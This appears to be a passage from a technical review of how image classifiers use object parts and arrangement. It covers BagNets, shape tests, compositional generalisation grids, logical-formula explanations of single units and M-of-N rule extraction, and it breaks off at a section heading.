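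With 33-pixel patches, the network ranked the correct label among its top five for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet. Some of the most useful patches had little to do with the object. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because photographs of tench tend to show someone holding up the fish.

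BagNets therefore show that a classifier can recognise most ImageNet pictures without using their overall arrangement. Standard networks might use it anyway, so Brendel and Bethge compared them with BagNets. In one test, they used a program to generate pictures with the same local textures as the originals but a scrambled layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found many of these pictures much harder to recognise. The program does not work for ResNets or DenseNets, another family of convolutional networks, so this result applies only to VGG.

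Another test measured whether distant parts of a picture affect the score independently. The researchers masked patches one at a time, then all together, and compared the drop in the score. A small example shows what different ways of combining wheels and windows would produce:

| How the car score combines the parts | Drop with wheels masked | Drop with windows masked | Drop with both masked |
|---|---|---|---|
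| Sum: 2 points for each part | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AND: 4 points only if both are present | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| OR: 4 points if either is present | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The joint drop equals the two separate drops added together only for the sum. BagNets have this property by design for patches that are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to it for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between parts. The measure was the correlation between the joint drop and the added drops. This does not completely rule out an AND, because the correlation would still be perfect if the joint drop were always half the added drops, as in the AND row.

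BagNet scores also correlated with VGG-16 scores, at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 as the patches grew from 9 to 33 pixels. Brendel and Bethge treat this as only a first hint. Overall, VGG-16 behaves a lot like a BagNet, and deeper networks resemble one less.

### Silhouettes with rearranged parts

Silhouettes remove the texture inside an object, so a network has to rely on the outline. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly, meaning that the correct label was among its top five. They rearranged the parts of each object while keeping most of the local edges. VGG-19 still classified five of the six correctly. The exception was a shirt, for which the top five included "sweatshirt". People who saw each silhouette for one second identified 23 per cent of the scrambled objects and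 97 per cent of the intact ones.

The researchers also did the reverse, keeping the overall shapes but giving them jagged edges. VGG-19 got none of the six right, and the correct label ranked 96th on average out of 1,000. Its top answers often included poodles and other curly-haired dogs. People still identified 92 per cent of these silhouettes after one second.

This contrast is striking, but it comes from six pictures and one network. Scrambling also had some effect on the network, which gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability on average when the silhouette was intact. Part of the gap between people and the network may come from how they answered. People wrote down what they saw, and all of them remarked that the scrambled objects weren't real examples. VGG-19 had to divide its probability among 1,000 labels, none of which describes a scrambled object.

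Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, cut silhouettes of animals across the middle, flipped the bottom half to face the other way, and rejoined the halves. According to the summary in *MindSet* (2024), which describes a toolbox of psychological tests for neural networks, people did much worse on these "Frankenstein" animals than on whole ones, while the networks did about equally well on both. Attempts to train the networks to use global shape failed. However, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, note that flipping half of a symmetrical shape does not disrupt it, and that silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

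### Two objects from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues therefore used pictures that can be arranged in two ways. Each picture consists of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one order and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. An image generator makes both images at once by refining the shared pieces so that each arrangement looks more like its intended object.

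A network gets a point only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent, of pairs. A network that added up evidence from the 16 pieces wherever they were would give both pictures the same label, so it would score zero. The researchers tested 86 networks, including these:

| Network | Type | Both pictures correct |
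|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Convolutional | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Convolutional | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Convolutional | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | Transformer | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | Transformer | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text | Transformer | 77.8% |

BagNet patches can cross the joins between pieces, so the BagNets' low scores suggest that the joins provide little useful information. ResNet-50 scores higher than any BagNet, so it probably uses arrangement for some of the pairs, but the difference is not large. If the set has 72 pairs, which is consistent with the percentages, ResNet-50 got 12 right and the best BagNet got four.

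Doshi and colleagues also compared how the networks represented the pictures internally. In ResNet-50, the representations of two pictures made from the same pieces remained more alike than those of two pictures of the same kind of object, through to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer that scored 77.8 per cent, the kind of object became more important just past the middle of the network.

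The highest-scoring networks were all transformers, but the architecture alone does not explain the gap. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 are transformers of similar design with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.35 and 74.96 per cent), yet their scores on the pairs differ by 54 percentage points, so the training must matter a great deal. Some popular ways of making networks prefer shape to texture had less effect. For example, training on pictures with altered textures increased this preference but hardly changed the scores on the pairs.

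One part of the study covers only transformers because it alters attention, the mechanism they use to pass information between image patches. DINOv2's score fell sharply when the researchers limited attention in its middle layers to patches one or two steps away, but changed little when they blocked those nearby patches and left the distant ones. DINOv2 therefore needs long-range connections to recognise these objects.

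The pieces in this test are arbitrary squares, so a piece might contain half an ear and some background. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to the layout of the whole object and does not directly test whether networks build objects from meaningful parts. *When Models See Wholes*, a conference poster by Doshi, Fel and colleagues from May 2026, still describes current networks as often relying heavily on local texture.

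Convolutional networks also have trouble recognising an object from fragments of its outline. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* reports that most networks did only slightly better than chance when choosing among 12 objects, however fragmented the pictures were. People got roughly 20 to 80 per cent right, depending on the fragmentation. Both people and networks did perfectly on the original colour pictures.

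### Arrangement that does not affect the label

If a network gives a scrambled picture the same label as the original, that label did not require the original arrangement, but some units in the network may still encode the arrangement. Suppose the score for "dog" is 2 points for fur plus 1 point for a properly arranged head, and the best competing label scores 1.5. An intact picture of a dog scores 3 and a scrambled one scores 2, so the network labels both "dog", even though the head unit is active only for the intact picture. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 could work as its weights suggest and still make no difference to the label on many photographs.

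A network may have information about shape that other cues overshadow, which Baker and colleagues call the latency problem. Their silhouettes remove many of those cues, so texture alone is less likely to explain the result. But they tested only the network's outputs, and its units may encode information that isn't needed to assign the labels it learned.

Other experiments suggest that convolutional networks can encode arrangement. In *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022) changed either the objects in a scene or their layout, and measured the effect inside AlexNet, two ResNets and a DenseNet. All four were more sensitive to layout in their early stages and to object identity in later ones. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* found that two convolutional networks trained on faces,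 an Inception network and a ResNet, detected changes to the arrangement of facial features. Telling faces apart may depend more on arrangement than classifying ImageNet images does, since every face has the same parts in nearly the same places.

Scrambled images are also a useful test of extracted rules that ignore position, since such a rule predicts the same label for a car and a scrambled car. The rule is correct in both cases if the network gives both images that label, but if scrambling changes the label, the rule has left out something that affects the network's output.

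### Training on part of a grid

To test new combinations, researchers choose two attributes and list all their possible pairs in a grid. They train a network on some of the cells and test it on the rest. With three colours and three shapes, for example, the grid might look like this:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Train | Train | Test |
| Blue | Test | Train | Train |
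| Green | Train | Test | Train |

Each colour and each shape appears in two training cells, so only the three held-out pairs are missing from training. The network has to classify the colour and the shape separately. A network that had learned only six templates, one for each training cell, would have none for a blue circle. The closest would be "red circle", "green circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", each with one attribute wrong.

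Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe such grids by n, the number of values for each attribute, and k, the number of training cells in which each value appears. A grid has nk training cells and n(n − k) test cells. The example has n = 3 and k = 2, so it has six training cells and three test cells.

ResNet-50, trained from scratch on several simple datasets with these settings, had near 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs but much lower accuracy on new ones. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by around 78 per cent. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, by between 3 and 17 per cent. The network had learned to recognise some attributes whatever they appeared with, while its answers for others depended on the combination.

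On larger grids, the network performed at chance on new pairs when its training covered less than 10 per cent of the cells. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 80 per cent when training covered 25 to 75 per cent of them, and to above 90 per cent on most datasets when coverage was higher. Adding colours or shapes also improved accuracy, even with the total number of pictures fixed. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test pairs. A transformer trained from scratch did no better than ResNet-50.

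### Attributes that add together

Uselis and colleagues also looked inside the network to see how it represented the pairs. A representation is additive if each attribute value contributes a fixed list of activations, whatever the other attribute is:

u(blue circle) = u(blue) + u(circle).

If colour and shape make additive contributions to a representation, the representation of a new pair can be calculated from familiar ones. Suppose two units have activations (2, 0) for a red circle, (0, 3) for a red square and (3, 4) for a blue square. Changing the square from red to blue adds (3, 1). Adding the same amount to the red circle's activations gives (2, 0) + (3, 1) = (5, 1) for a blue circle, even though no training picture had one.

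Uselis and colleagues proved that, if the representation is perfectly additive and its components are sufficiently independent, two training cells per value are enough to classify every new pair correctly. The calculation above also requires a chain of comparisons connecting all the training cells. If red and blue appeared only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, each value would still have two cells, but no chain would connect the two groups.

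In practice, ResNet-50 needed much more variety before its representation became close to additive. R², the share of the variation in activations that the sum of separate contributions accounts for, rose above 0.8 only when training covered more than about 75 per cent of the grid. When the network had trained on 25 per cent of the grid, a simple classifier trained on all the pairs could already read each attribute almost perfectly from the activations. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but those for new pairs fell where the classifier trained on familiar pairs misread them.

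An additive representation does not need a separate unit for each attribute. The earlier pair of hidden units is additive even though each unit mixes colour with shape. Changing red to blue adds (1, 1), and changing a square to a circle adds (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1).

Pretrained networks did better than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but none was perfect. Uselis and colleagues tested two pretrained convolutional ResNet-50s and two pretrained transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. With two training cells per value, the best network scored above 90 per cent on at least one attribute in each dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on attributes related to shape. All four improved when the final classifier was trained on more varied combinations.

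In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) later argued that additivity is necessary as well as useful. They proved that, under standard training and three conditions on how a network should generalise, its representation must be a sum of contributions from each attribute, with the contributions of different attributes at right angles to each other. They found that CLIP, DINO and SigLIP partly have this structure, and that networks with more of it did better on new combinations. This correlation across trained networks does not show that making a network's representation more additive would improve its answers.

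### Why new combinations fail

A network may do poorly on new pairs because its training data contains too little information, rather than because it cannot combine attributes. Uselis and colleagues gave ResNet-50 up to four times as many training pictures without adding new combinations, and its accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent on unseen pairs. They conclude that more data of the same kind is not enough. However, this experiment used k = 1, so each value appeared with only one partner. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, the pictures do not show whether a label refers to the colour or the shape, however many of them there are. The failures at k = 2 are better evidence about the network, because the training pictures there did separate the attributes.

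*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) includes a control model trained on an ideal representation of each scene, so it did not have to work out the attributes from pixels. It was nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but it too did notably worse on new ones when its training data was less varied. Across the networks in the study, less variety raised accuracy on familiar combinations and lowered it on new ones. A model can therefore score well on ordinary test pictures and still fail to generalise.

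Variety also matters for image generators. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested them on similar grids and found that covering more combinations helped more than adding pictures of each combination.

A network's design also affects how well it handles new combinations. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models and introduced Attribute Invariant Networks, which improved accuracy by 23.43 per cent over the baselines. Their design adds 16 per cent more parameters, compared with 600 per cent for fully separate processing of each attribute.

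## Logical formulas for single units in scene classifiers

Olah and colleagues worked out by hand what many of InceptionV1's units respond to. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method that labels units automatically. It uses a probing dataset of pictures in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each of many concepts, such as "water" or "bed".

The method runs these pictures through the network and enlarges one unit's activation maps to the size of the pictures. It sets a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed, and counts the pixels above it as active. It then compares the active pixels with each concept's pixels by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either, each summed over the whole dataset. It labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU.

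IoU suits rare events better than simple agreement does. The rule "never active" would agree with the unit on 99.5 per cent of pixels, but its IoU would be 0.

### From one label to a formula

A single label can be too narrow to describe a unit. In a network that recognises scenes, Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas instead of single concepts. For this unit, a formula of three concepts reached an IoU of 0.12 and one of ten reached 0.17. The ten-concept formula covers pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields.

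Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained on Places365 to name the scene in a picture. Their labels came from Broden, the dataset built for Network Dissection, and covered 1,105 concepts of four kinds: scenes such as "street", objects such as "flower", parts such as "headboard", and colours. A scene label covers the whole picture, so one pixel can be labelled "street", "car" and "red" at once.

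A formula joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and is true or false at each pixel. Six pixels are enough to show how the scores work. The first four rows below are from an example in La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, and the others combine them.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | In both / in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
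| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| A OR C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| B OR C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| C AND NOT A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| (C AND NOT A) OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.75 |

The unit is active on pixels 1 to 3, and concept A covers pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6. They share two pixels and together cover five, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 2/5. Network Dissection would label this unit with concept B. AND raises the score here by removing pixel 4, where the unit is inactive, while OR can raise it by adding active pixels that the first concept misses.

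With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion ways to chain three together, too many to try them all. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which builds formulas step by step and keeps only the best few at each step. They kept ten. For a unit that responds to water, the search began with "water", which had an IoU of 0.14. Adding "OR river" raised the IoU to 0.15, and then adding "AND NOT blue" raised it to 0.16.

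Beam search can miss the best formula. In the six-pixel example, suppose the search keeps three formulas at each step. It starts with A, B and C, then keeps the three best pairs, which are A AND B, A OR C and B OR C. No extension of these pairs scores above 0.67, so the search returns A AND B. The formula that scores 0.75 starts from C AND NOT A, which the search dropped because that pair scores only 0.33.

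The mean IoU across all units in the layer rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 per cent. Longer formulas added little. Part of the increase is automatic, because the best formula of up to ten concepts cannot score lower than the best single concept, and with so many possible formulas, some will fit slightly better by chance.

Even the improved scores are low. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) split these scores into two measures for three-concept formulas on the same kind of network. On average, a formula covered only 15 per cent of the area where its unit was active, and the unit was active on only 18 per cent of the area the formula covered, so such a formula is a poor rule for when the unit is active.

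### Units with a coherent meaning

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of the units, or 69 per cent, had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31 per cent were polysemantic, like the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

| What the unit responds to | Units | Example, cut to three concepts |
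|---|---|---|
| One visual theme, with related words | 50 | sink OR bathtub OR toilet |
| One visual theme, with unrelated words | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

For the 28 units in the second row, the formula gives only clues, and a person has to find the concept that explains it by looking at the pictures. Cradles, buses and fire escapes have little in common as words, but Mu and Andreas saw vertical rails in all of them. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only list things that tend to have them.

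La Rosa and colleagues report that most formulas at this threshold use OR. A formula such as "sink OR bathtub OR toilet" lists alternatives, just as InceptionV1's final dog-head unit accepts heads facing left or right. It does not describe a whole made of parts. The AND in these formulas cannot describe one either, because it requires both labels on the same pixel. "Wheel AND window" would be false almost everywhere, even in a photograph of a car. AND can restrict an object to a colour or a scene, as in "table AND dining room". Describing how parts form a whole would require relations such as "above" and "below", which Mu and Andreas left for later work. Harth added relative position to the formulas in 2022.

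### Accuracy and altered pictures

A unit with a clear formula might still contribute little to correct answers. For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy when that unit was active and compared it with the IoU of the unit's formula. The correlation was 0.31, so IoU accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in accuracy between units. This correlation may come from the scenes rather than the units. Bathrooms, for example, may be easy both to label and to recognise.

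The same analysis gave a correlation of −0.60 in a second network, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Its best-explained units responded to superficial cues, such as the word "nobody", that often lead to wrong answers. A high IoU means that a unit closely matches concepts on the list, and whether this is associated with good performance depends on which concepts are listed.

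Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to predict how changes to a picture would alter the network's answer. The last layer's units feed the scene scores directly, so the weights show which units contribute most to each scene. One of the main contributors to "swimming hole" was a unit for water that isn't blue. When the researchers turned the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, ResNet-18 and three other networks trained on Places365 no longer answered "swimming hole". Three of the four answered "grotto" and one answered "hot spring".

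Another unit contributed to "clean room" predictions but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed ResNet-18's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". The other networks did not make this mistake, and one reasonably predicted "igloo".

These are selected examples, and Mu and Andreas claim only that such pictures are possible in some cases. The examples also provide little evidence about the chosen unit by itself, because turning water blue affects every unit that is sensitive to colour. The other networks have different units but also changed their answers, which points to a bias in the training pictures, as Mu and Andreas suggest. The igloo example is better evidence about ResNet-18 in particular. A direct test would be to set the unit's activation to zero, without changing the picture, and check whether the answer changes.

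### Formulas for weaker activations

A threshold at the top 0.5 per cent ignores most of a unit's activations, although the network also uses weaker ones. La Rosa and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, then searched for a three-concept formula for each range. They again studied the last layer of ResNet-18.

| Range | Mean IoU | Units whose formula is a default |
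|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest activations) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest activations) | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas for the lowest activations have the best scores but are the least informative, and are often lists of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, every activation range gave formulas of this kind. The search returns them by default when the activations follow no concept.

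Defaults can score well because IoU depends on how much of the image the two regions cover. Two unrelated regions that each cover a random half of the pixels will, on average, overlap on a quarter of the image and together cover three quarters, so their IoU is about 0.33. If each covers 0.5 per cent, it is about 0.0025. An IoU of 0.09 for the highest activations may therefore be stronger evidence than 0.27 for the lowest. A fair comparison would also account for the search, which picks the best of a very large number of formulas and so raises the score achievable by chance.

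In the higher ranges, the formulas often became more specific as activations rose. One unit, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific surroundings. Weaker activations also tended to lie around the object that the strongest ones picked out. Other units had unrelated formulas at different activation strengths, such as one whose formulas included windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as coherent only if all five of its formulas were related, and about 85 per cent of units failed this test. Mu and Andreas, using only the highest activations, judged 31 per cent incoherent. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective.

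This is a problem for rules that treat a unit as either active or inactive, since "active" may mean different things at different strengths. "Inactive" can be ambiguous too. In a DenseNet layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, default formulas were concentrated in the middle range, around zero, and only 5 per cent of units had a default formula for their most negative activations. A single cut-off would group those activations with the uninformative ones near zero.

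### Labels from another network

All these formulas depend on which concepts people have marked, and marking every pixel by hand takes a lot of work. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human labels with those of a segmentation model, a network that assigns each pixel to a concept. The model accepts any list of concepts in words, including ones that were not in its training data. The user can supply separate lists for objects, parts and colours, and the model labels the pictures once for each list. The search for formulas then works as before.

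On pictures that also have human labels, the two versions scored about the same. In the highest of the five activation ranges, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human ones. The formulas agreed less, sharing only 56 per cent of their concepts in that range. Some of the disagreements are trivial, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. Others come from the model's mistakes, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. Agreement was much higher in the two lowest ranges, at 86 and 91 per cent, but many of the formulas there are defaults.

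The method is most useful where no suitable human labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested it on a classifier of bird species. When they probed the network with ordinary labelled scenes, they got concepts irrelevant to its task, such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. When they used photographs of birds and a list of bird species, parts and colours, the formulas described features that help tell birds apart. A hundred people rated the concepts' relevance to the task from 1 to 5. The average was 4.30 for the formulas from the bird photographs and 1.51 for those from the labelled scenes.

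One drawback is that the formula now depends on two networks. If the segmentation model systematically confuses two things, the formula will contain the same error, whatever the unit responds to.

### The best possible formula

A formula may also fit poorly because beam search missed a better one. La Rosa and Gilpin addressed this in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* with a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those it allows.

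The search avoids scoring most formulas by first calculating the highest score they could reach. In the six-pixel example, A covers two of the three active pixels. AND and AND NOT can only remove pixels, so no formula that extends A with those connectives can share more than two pixels with the unit, and its IoU cannot exceed 2/3. Once the search finds a formula that scores 0.75, it can discard all of these without scoring them. It tightens these limits by counting pixels with one label separately from pixels with several. For instance, a pixel with only one label can never satisfy an AND of two concepts, so the effect of AND on those pixels is known exactly. With the Broden labels, the search took about 96 minutes per ResNet-18 unit, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search.

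The guarantee covers formulas of up to three different concepts, added one at a time with AND, OR or AND NOT. This leaves out some simple functions, such as the car unit's rule at threshold 2.5, "any two of A, B and C", which cannot be written without using a concept twice.

Comparing the two searches on the last convolutional layer of three scene classifiers gave these results:

| Network | Units where beam search missed the optimal formula | Mean IoU on units where the two differ: beam search | Optimal search |
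|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search therefore comes very close to the best score even when it misses the best formula, so the low scores in earlier work mostly had other causes.

Formulas with similar scores can describe very different things. For one AlexNet unit, beam search returned a formula for outdoor roads, "(road AND street) AND NOT white", with an IoU of 0.0281. The optimal formula described indoor floors, "(waiting room OR poolroom) AND floor", with an IoU of 0.0313. When such different formulas fit almost equally well, optimality is weak evidence that a formula correctly describes the unit. The unit may respond to something roads and floors have in common, such as flat ground, or to both separately.

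### Clauses that the data cannot test

In some cases the two searches returned the same three concepts with the same IoU, but connected them differently. For one unit, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The formulas disagree about only one kind of pixel:

| Pixel | Beam search formula | Optimal search formula | Occurs in the data |
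|---|---|---|---|
| Ball pit, not in a dining room | true | true | yes |
| Flower, not in a dining room | true | true | yes |
| Flower in a dining room | false | false | yes |
| Ball pit in a dining room | false | true | no |

According to the first formula, the unit should be inactive for a ball pit in a dining room, but no picture in the dataset shows one, so this prediction is untested. La Rosa and Gilpin treat the second formula as correct because it applies the exception only to flowers, where the data can support it. But under that formula the unit should be active for a ball pit in a dining room, which is equally untested. Testing the unit on an altered picture like those of Mu and Andreas, with a ball pit pasted into a dining room, could show which prediction is correct.

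Other clauses have no effect because of how the labels work. For another unit, the two searches gave "(highway OR bridge) AND NOT sky" and "(highway AND NOT sky) OR bridge", again with equal scores. "Highway" is a scene label that includes the sky in the picture, so excluding sky narrows it to the rest of the scene. "Bridge" is an object label, and the equal scores suggest that "AND NOT sky" removes few or no pixels from it. A reader could take the clause to mean that the unit ignores bridges in pictures with visible sky, but neither formula implies this.

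The optimal search skips the simplest cases, in which a concept after AND NOT never overlaps with anything before it. The ball-pit clause passes this check because dining rooms overlap with flowers. To find such clauses, one would have to count the pixels that test each part of a formula and report the parts with none.

### Reasons for a low score

Researchers often treat a unit as uninterpretable if its IoU is below 0.04. If the best possible formula scores below that threshold, the search did not cause the low score, but several other explanations are possible.

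The list of concepts may lack the right one, as with vertical rails. La Rosa and Gilpin fixed this for one unit in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations*. The unit's formula was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, but its active regions looked like shops and shop windows. When they added those concepts to the list, the search selected them and the score rose. The search would not have selected the new concepts if they had fitted worse, so this was a fair test of whether they described the unit better.

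The formula language may be too limited to describe some units. A unit that responds to ten kinds of sports ground needs a formula with more than three concepts, and one that responds to windows above wheels needs a formula that includes a spatial relation. A higher score from a longer or richer formula would support this explanation, provided that the gain is larger than would be expected by chance from searching more formulas.

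The threshold can also lower the score. Suppose streets cover 5 per cent of all pixels and a unit detects them perfectly, meaning it is more active on every street pixel than anywhere else. The top 0.5 per cent of its activations all lie on streets, but the IoU is only 0.5/5 = 0.1. A unit's activation map also has a much lower resolution than the image, so even a perfect detector would not follow an object's outline closely.

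Finally, the unit may be polysemantic, or it may carry a small share of many features in superposition. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that explanations of single units cannot detect concepts spread over several units. A low score alone cannot distinguish these possibilities or show that the network lacks the concept.

### Coincidence and computation

Even a formula with a perfect score would describe only what a unit's activations coincide with. The search never examines the earlier layers or their weights, so "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" does not show that earlier units detect water, rivers and blueness, or that the blue unit has a negative weight. The formula would be the same if the unit matched stored templates of muddy water. Pedagogical methods of rule extraction have the same limit.

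Mu and Andreas warn against taking a formula as causal proof that a network encodes a concept. A formula that contains "boat" might fit a unit that responds to the water around boats, because the two usually appear together.

La Rosa and colleagues tried to check for this by hiding everything in a picture except the region that the formula covers and comparing the unit's activations before and after. Their similarity score is 1 when the activation pattern is unchanged. For three-concept formulas at the usual threshold, the average was 0.57, so the surroundings often seem to matter. But the score was 0.64 for the lowest range of activations, where most formulas are defaults. A formula that lists common colours covers much of the picture, so the test hides little of it and the activations change less, whether or not the unit responds to those colours.

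## M-of-N rules for each layer of small image classifiers

The formulas in the last section describe a unit by the concepts people have labelled in images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez instead describe a unit by its inputs, with rules such as "this unit is active if at least three of these four inputs are". Their rules can therefore describe a network's computation layer by layer, although the literals have no names.

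To test an old argument against extracting such rules, Odense and d'Avila Garcez measured how accurate the rules for each layer could be at different lengths. According to this argument, a network represents each concept as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. If so, no single unit represents a particular concept, and a rule about one unit will be either too long to understand or too inaccurate to trust. Frosst and Hinton argued along these lines in 2017, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues still describe networks this way in their review.

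### Choosing the cut-offs

The method first turns the unit's activation into a literal that is true above a cut-off and false below it. It picks the cut-off with the highest information gain, which is the one that most reduces uncertainty about the network's label. Uncertainty is −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the share of pictures with a given label. If a network labels four pictures "shirt" and four "boot", the uncertainty is 1 bit. A cut-off with three shirts and one boot above it, and one shirt and three boots below it, leaves 0.81 bits, so its gain is 0.19 bits. In this example, a cut-off that separates the labels perfectly has a gain of 1 bit.

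The unit's inputs then get their own cut-offs in the same way, except that these must be informative about the unit's literal instead of the label. Negative weights again produce negated literals.

In a convolutional layer, each rule covers only the position in the map that is most informative about the label. Its literals refer to particular places in the patch below that position, so the rule keeps the spatial arrangement of its inputs. The rule may not hold at other positions because image content varies across the picture, even though the weights are the same everywhere. A good cut-off for a pixel near the edge may be a poor one for a pixel in the centre.

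### Trading length against error

With 25 inputs, there are more than 400 million ways to choose a set of literals and a value of M. The method sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only rules that use the first N of them. That leaves 325 rules, plus "always active" and "never active". It scores each rule by

L = E + βC

and returns the one with the lowest score. E is the share of test examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, C is the rule's complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity counts.

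A rule's complexity, C, depends on the number of literals needed to write it as a list of conjunctions. A 3-of-4 rule becomes four conjunctions of three literals each, so its length is 12. An M-of-N rule has length M × (N choose M). C is the logarithm of this length divided by the logarithm of the greatest length possible with the available inputs, so it runs from 0 to 1. With 25 inputs, the longest rule is 13-of-25, with 67,603,900 literals.

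Odense and d'Avila Garcez demonstrate the method on a first-layer unit in their clothing classifier, which they trained on the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The unit's 25 inputs are the pixels in its patch. The search found three rules as the penalty grew, and their published errors are enough to work out the scores:

| Rule | Length | C | E | L at β = 0 | L at β = 0.1 | L at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
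| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 | **0.025** | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.043 | **0.057** | 0.181 |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 | **0.130** |

The 3-of-4 rule drops 21 of the 25 pixels and is wrong on 4.3 per cent of examples. The paper prints this error as "0.043%", but that must be a slip, because it also gives an error of "0.013%" for final-layer rules that are 98.7 per cent accurate in its own table. In his doctoral thesis, *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) applies the method to another unit of this kind and equates an error of 0.061 with 93.9 per cent accuracy.

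The search preferred the 1-of-1 rule to "always active" and "never active", which also have zero complexity. The unit's literal must therefore be true on between 13 and 87 per cent of the examples. This makes the two longer rules informative, because an error of 2.5 per cent would mean little if the unit were almost never active. The literal matters less to the network's answer. Its information gain is 0.015, under 1 per cent of the uncertainty about ten equally common labels.

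The complexity measure is also open to question, because it expands a short rule such as "at least five of these thirteen pixels are bright" into a list of 1,287 conjunctions. Odense concedes that some rules may have simpler forms than the one he counts, and that a simple rule is not always easy to understand.

### Results by layer

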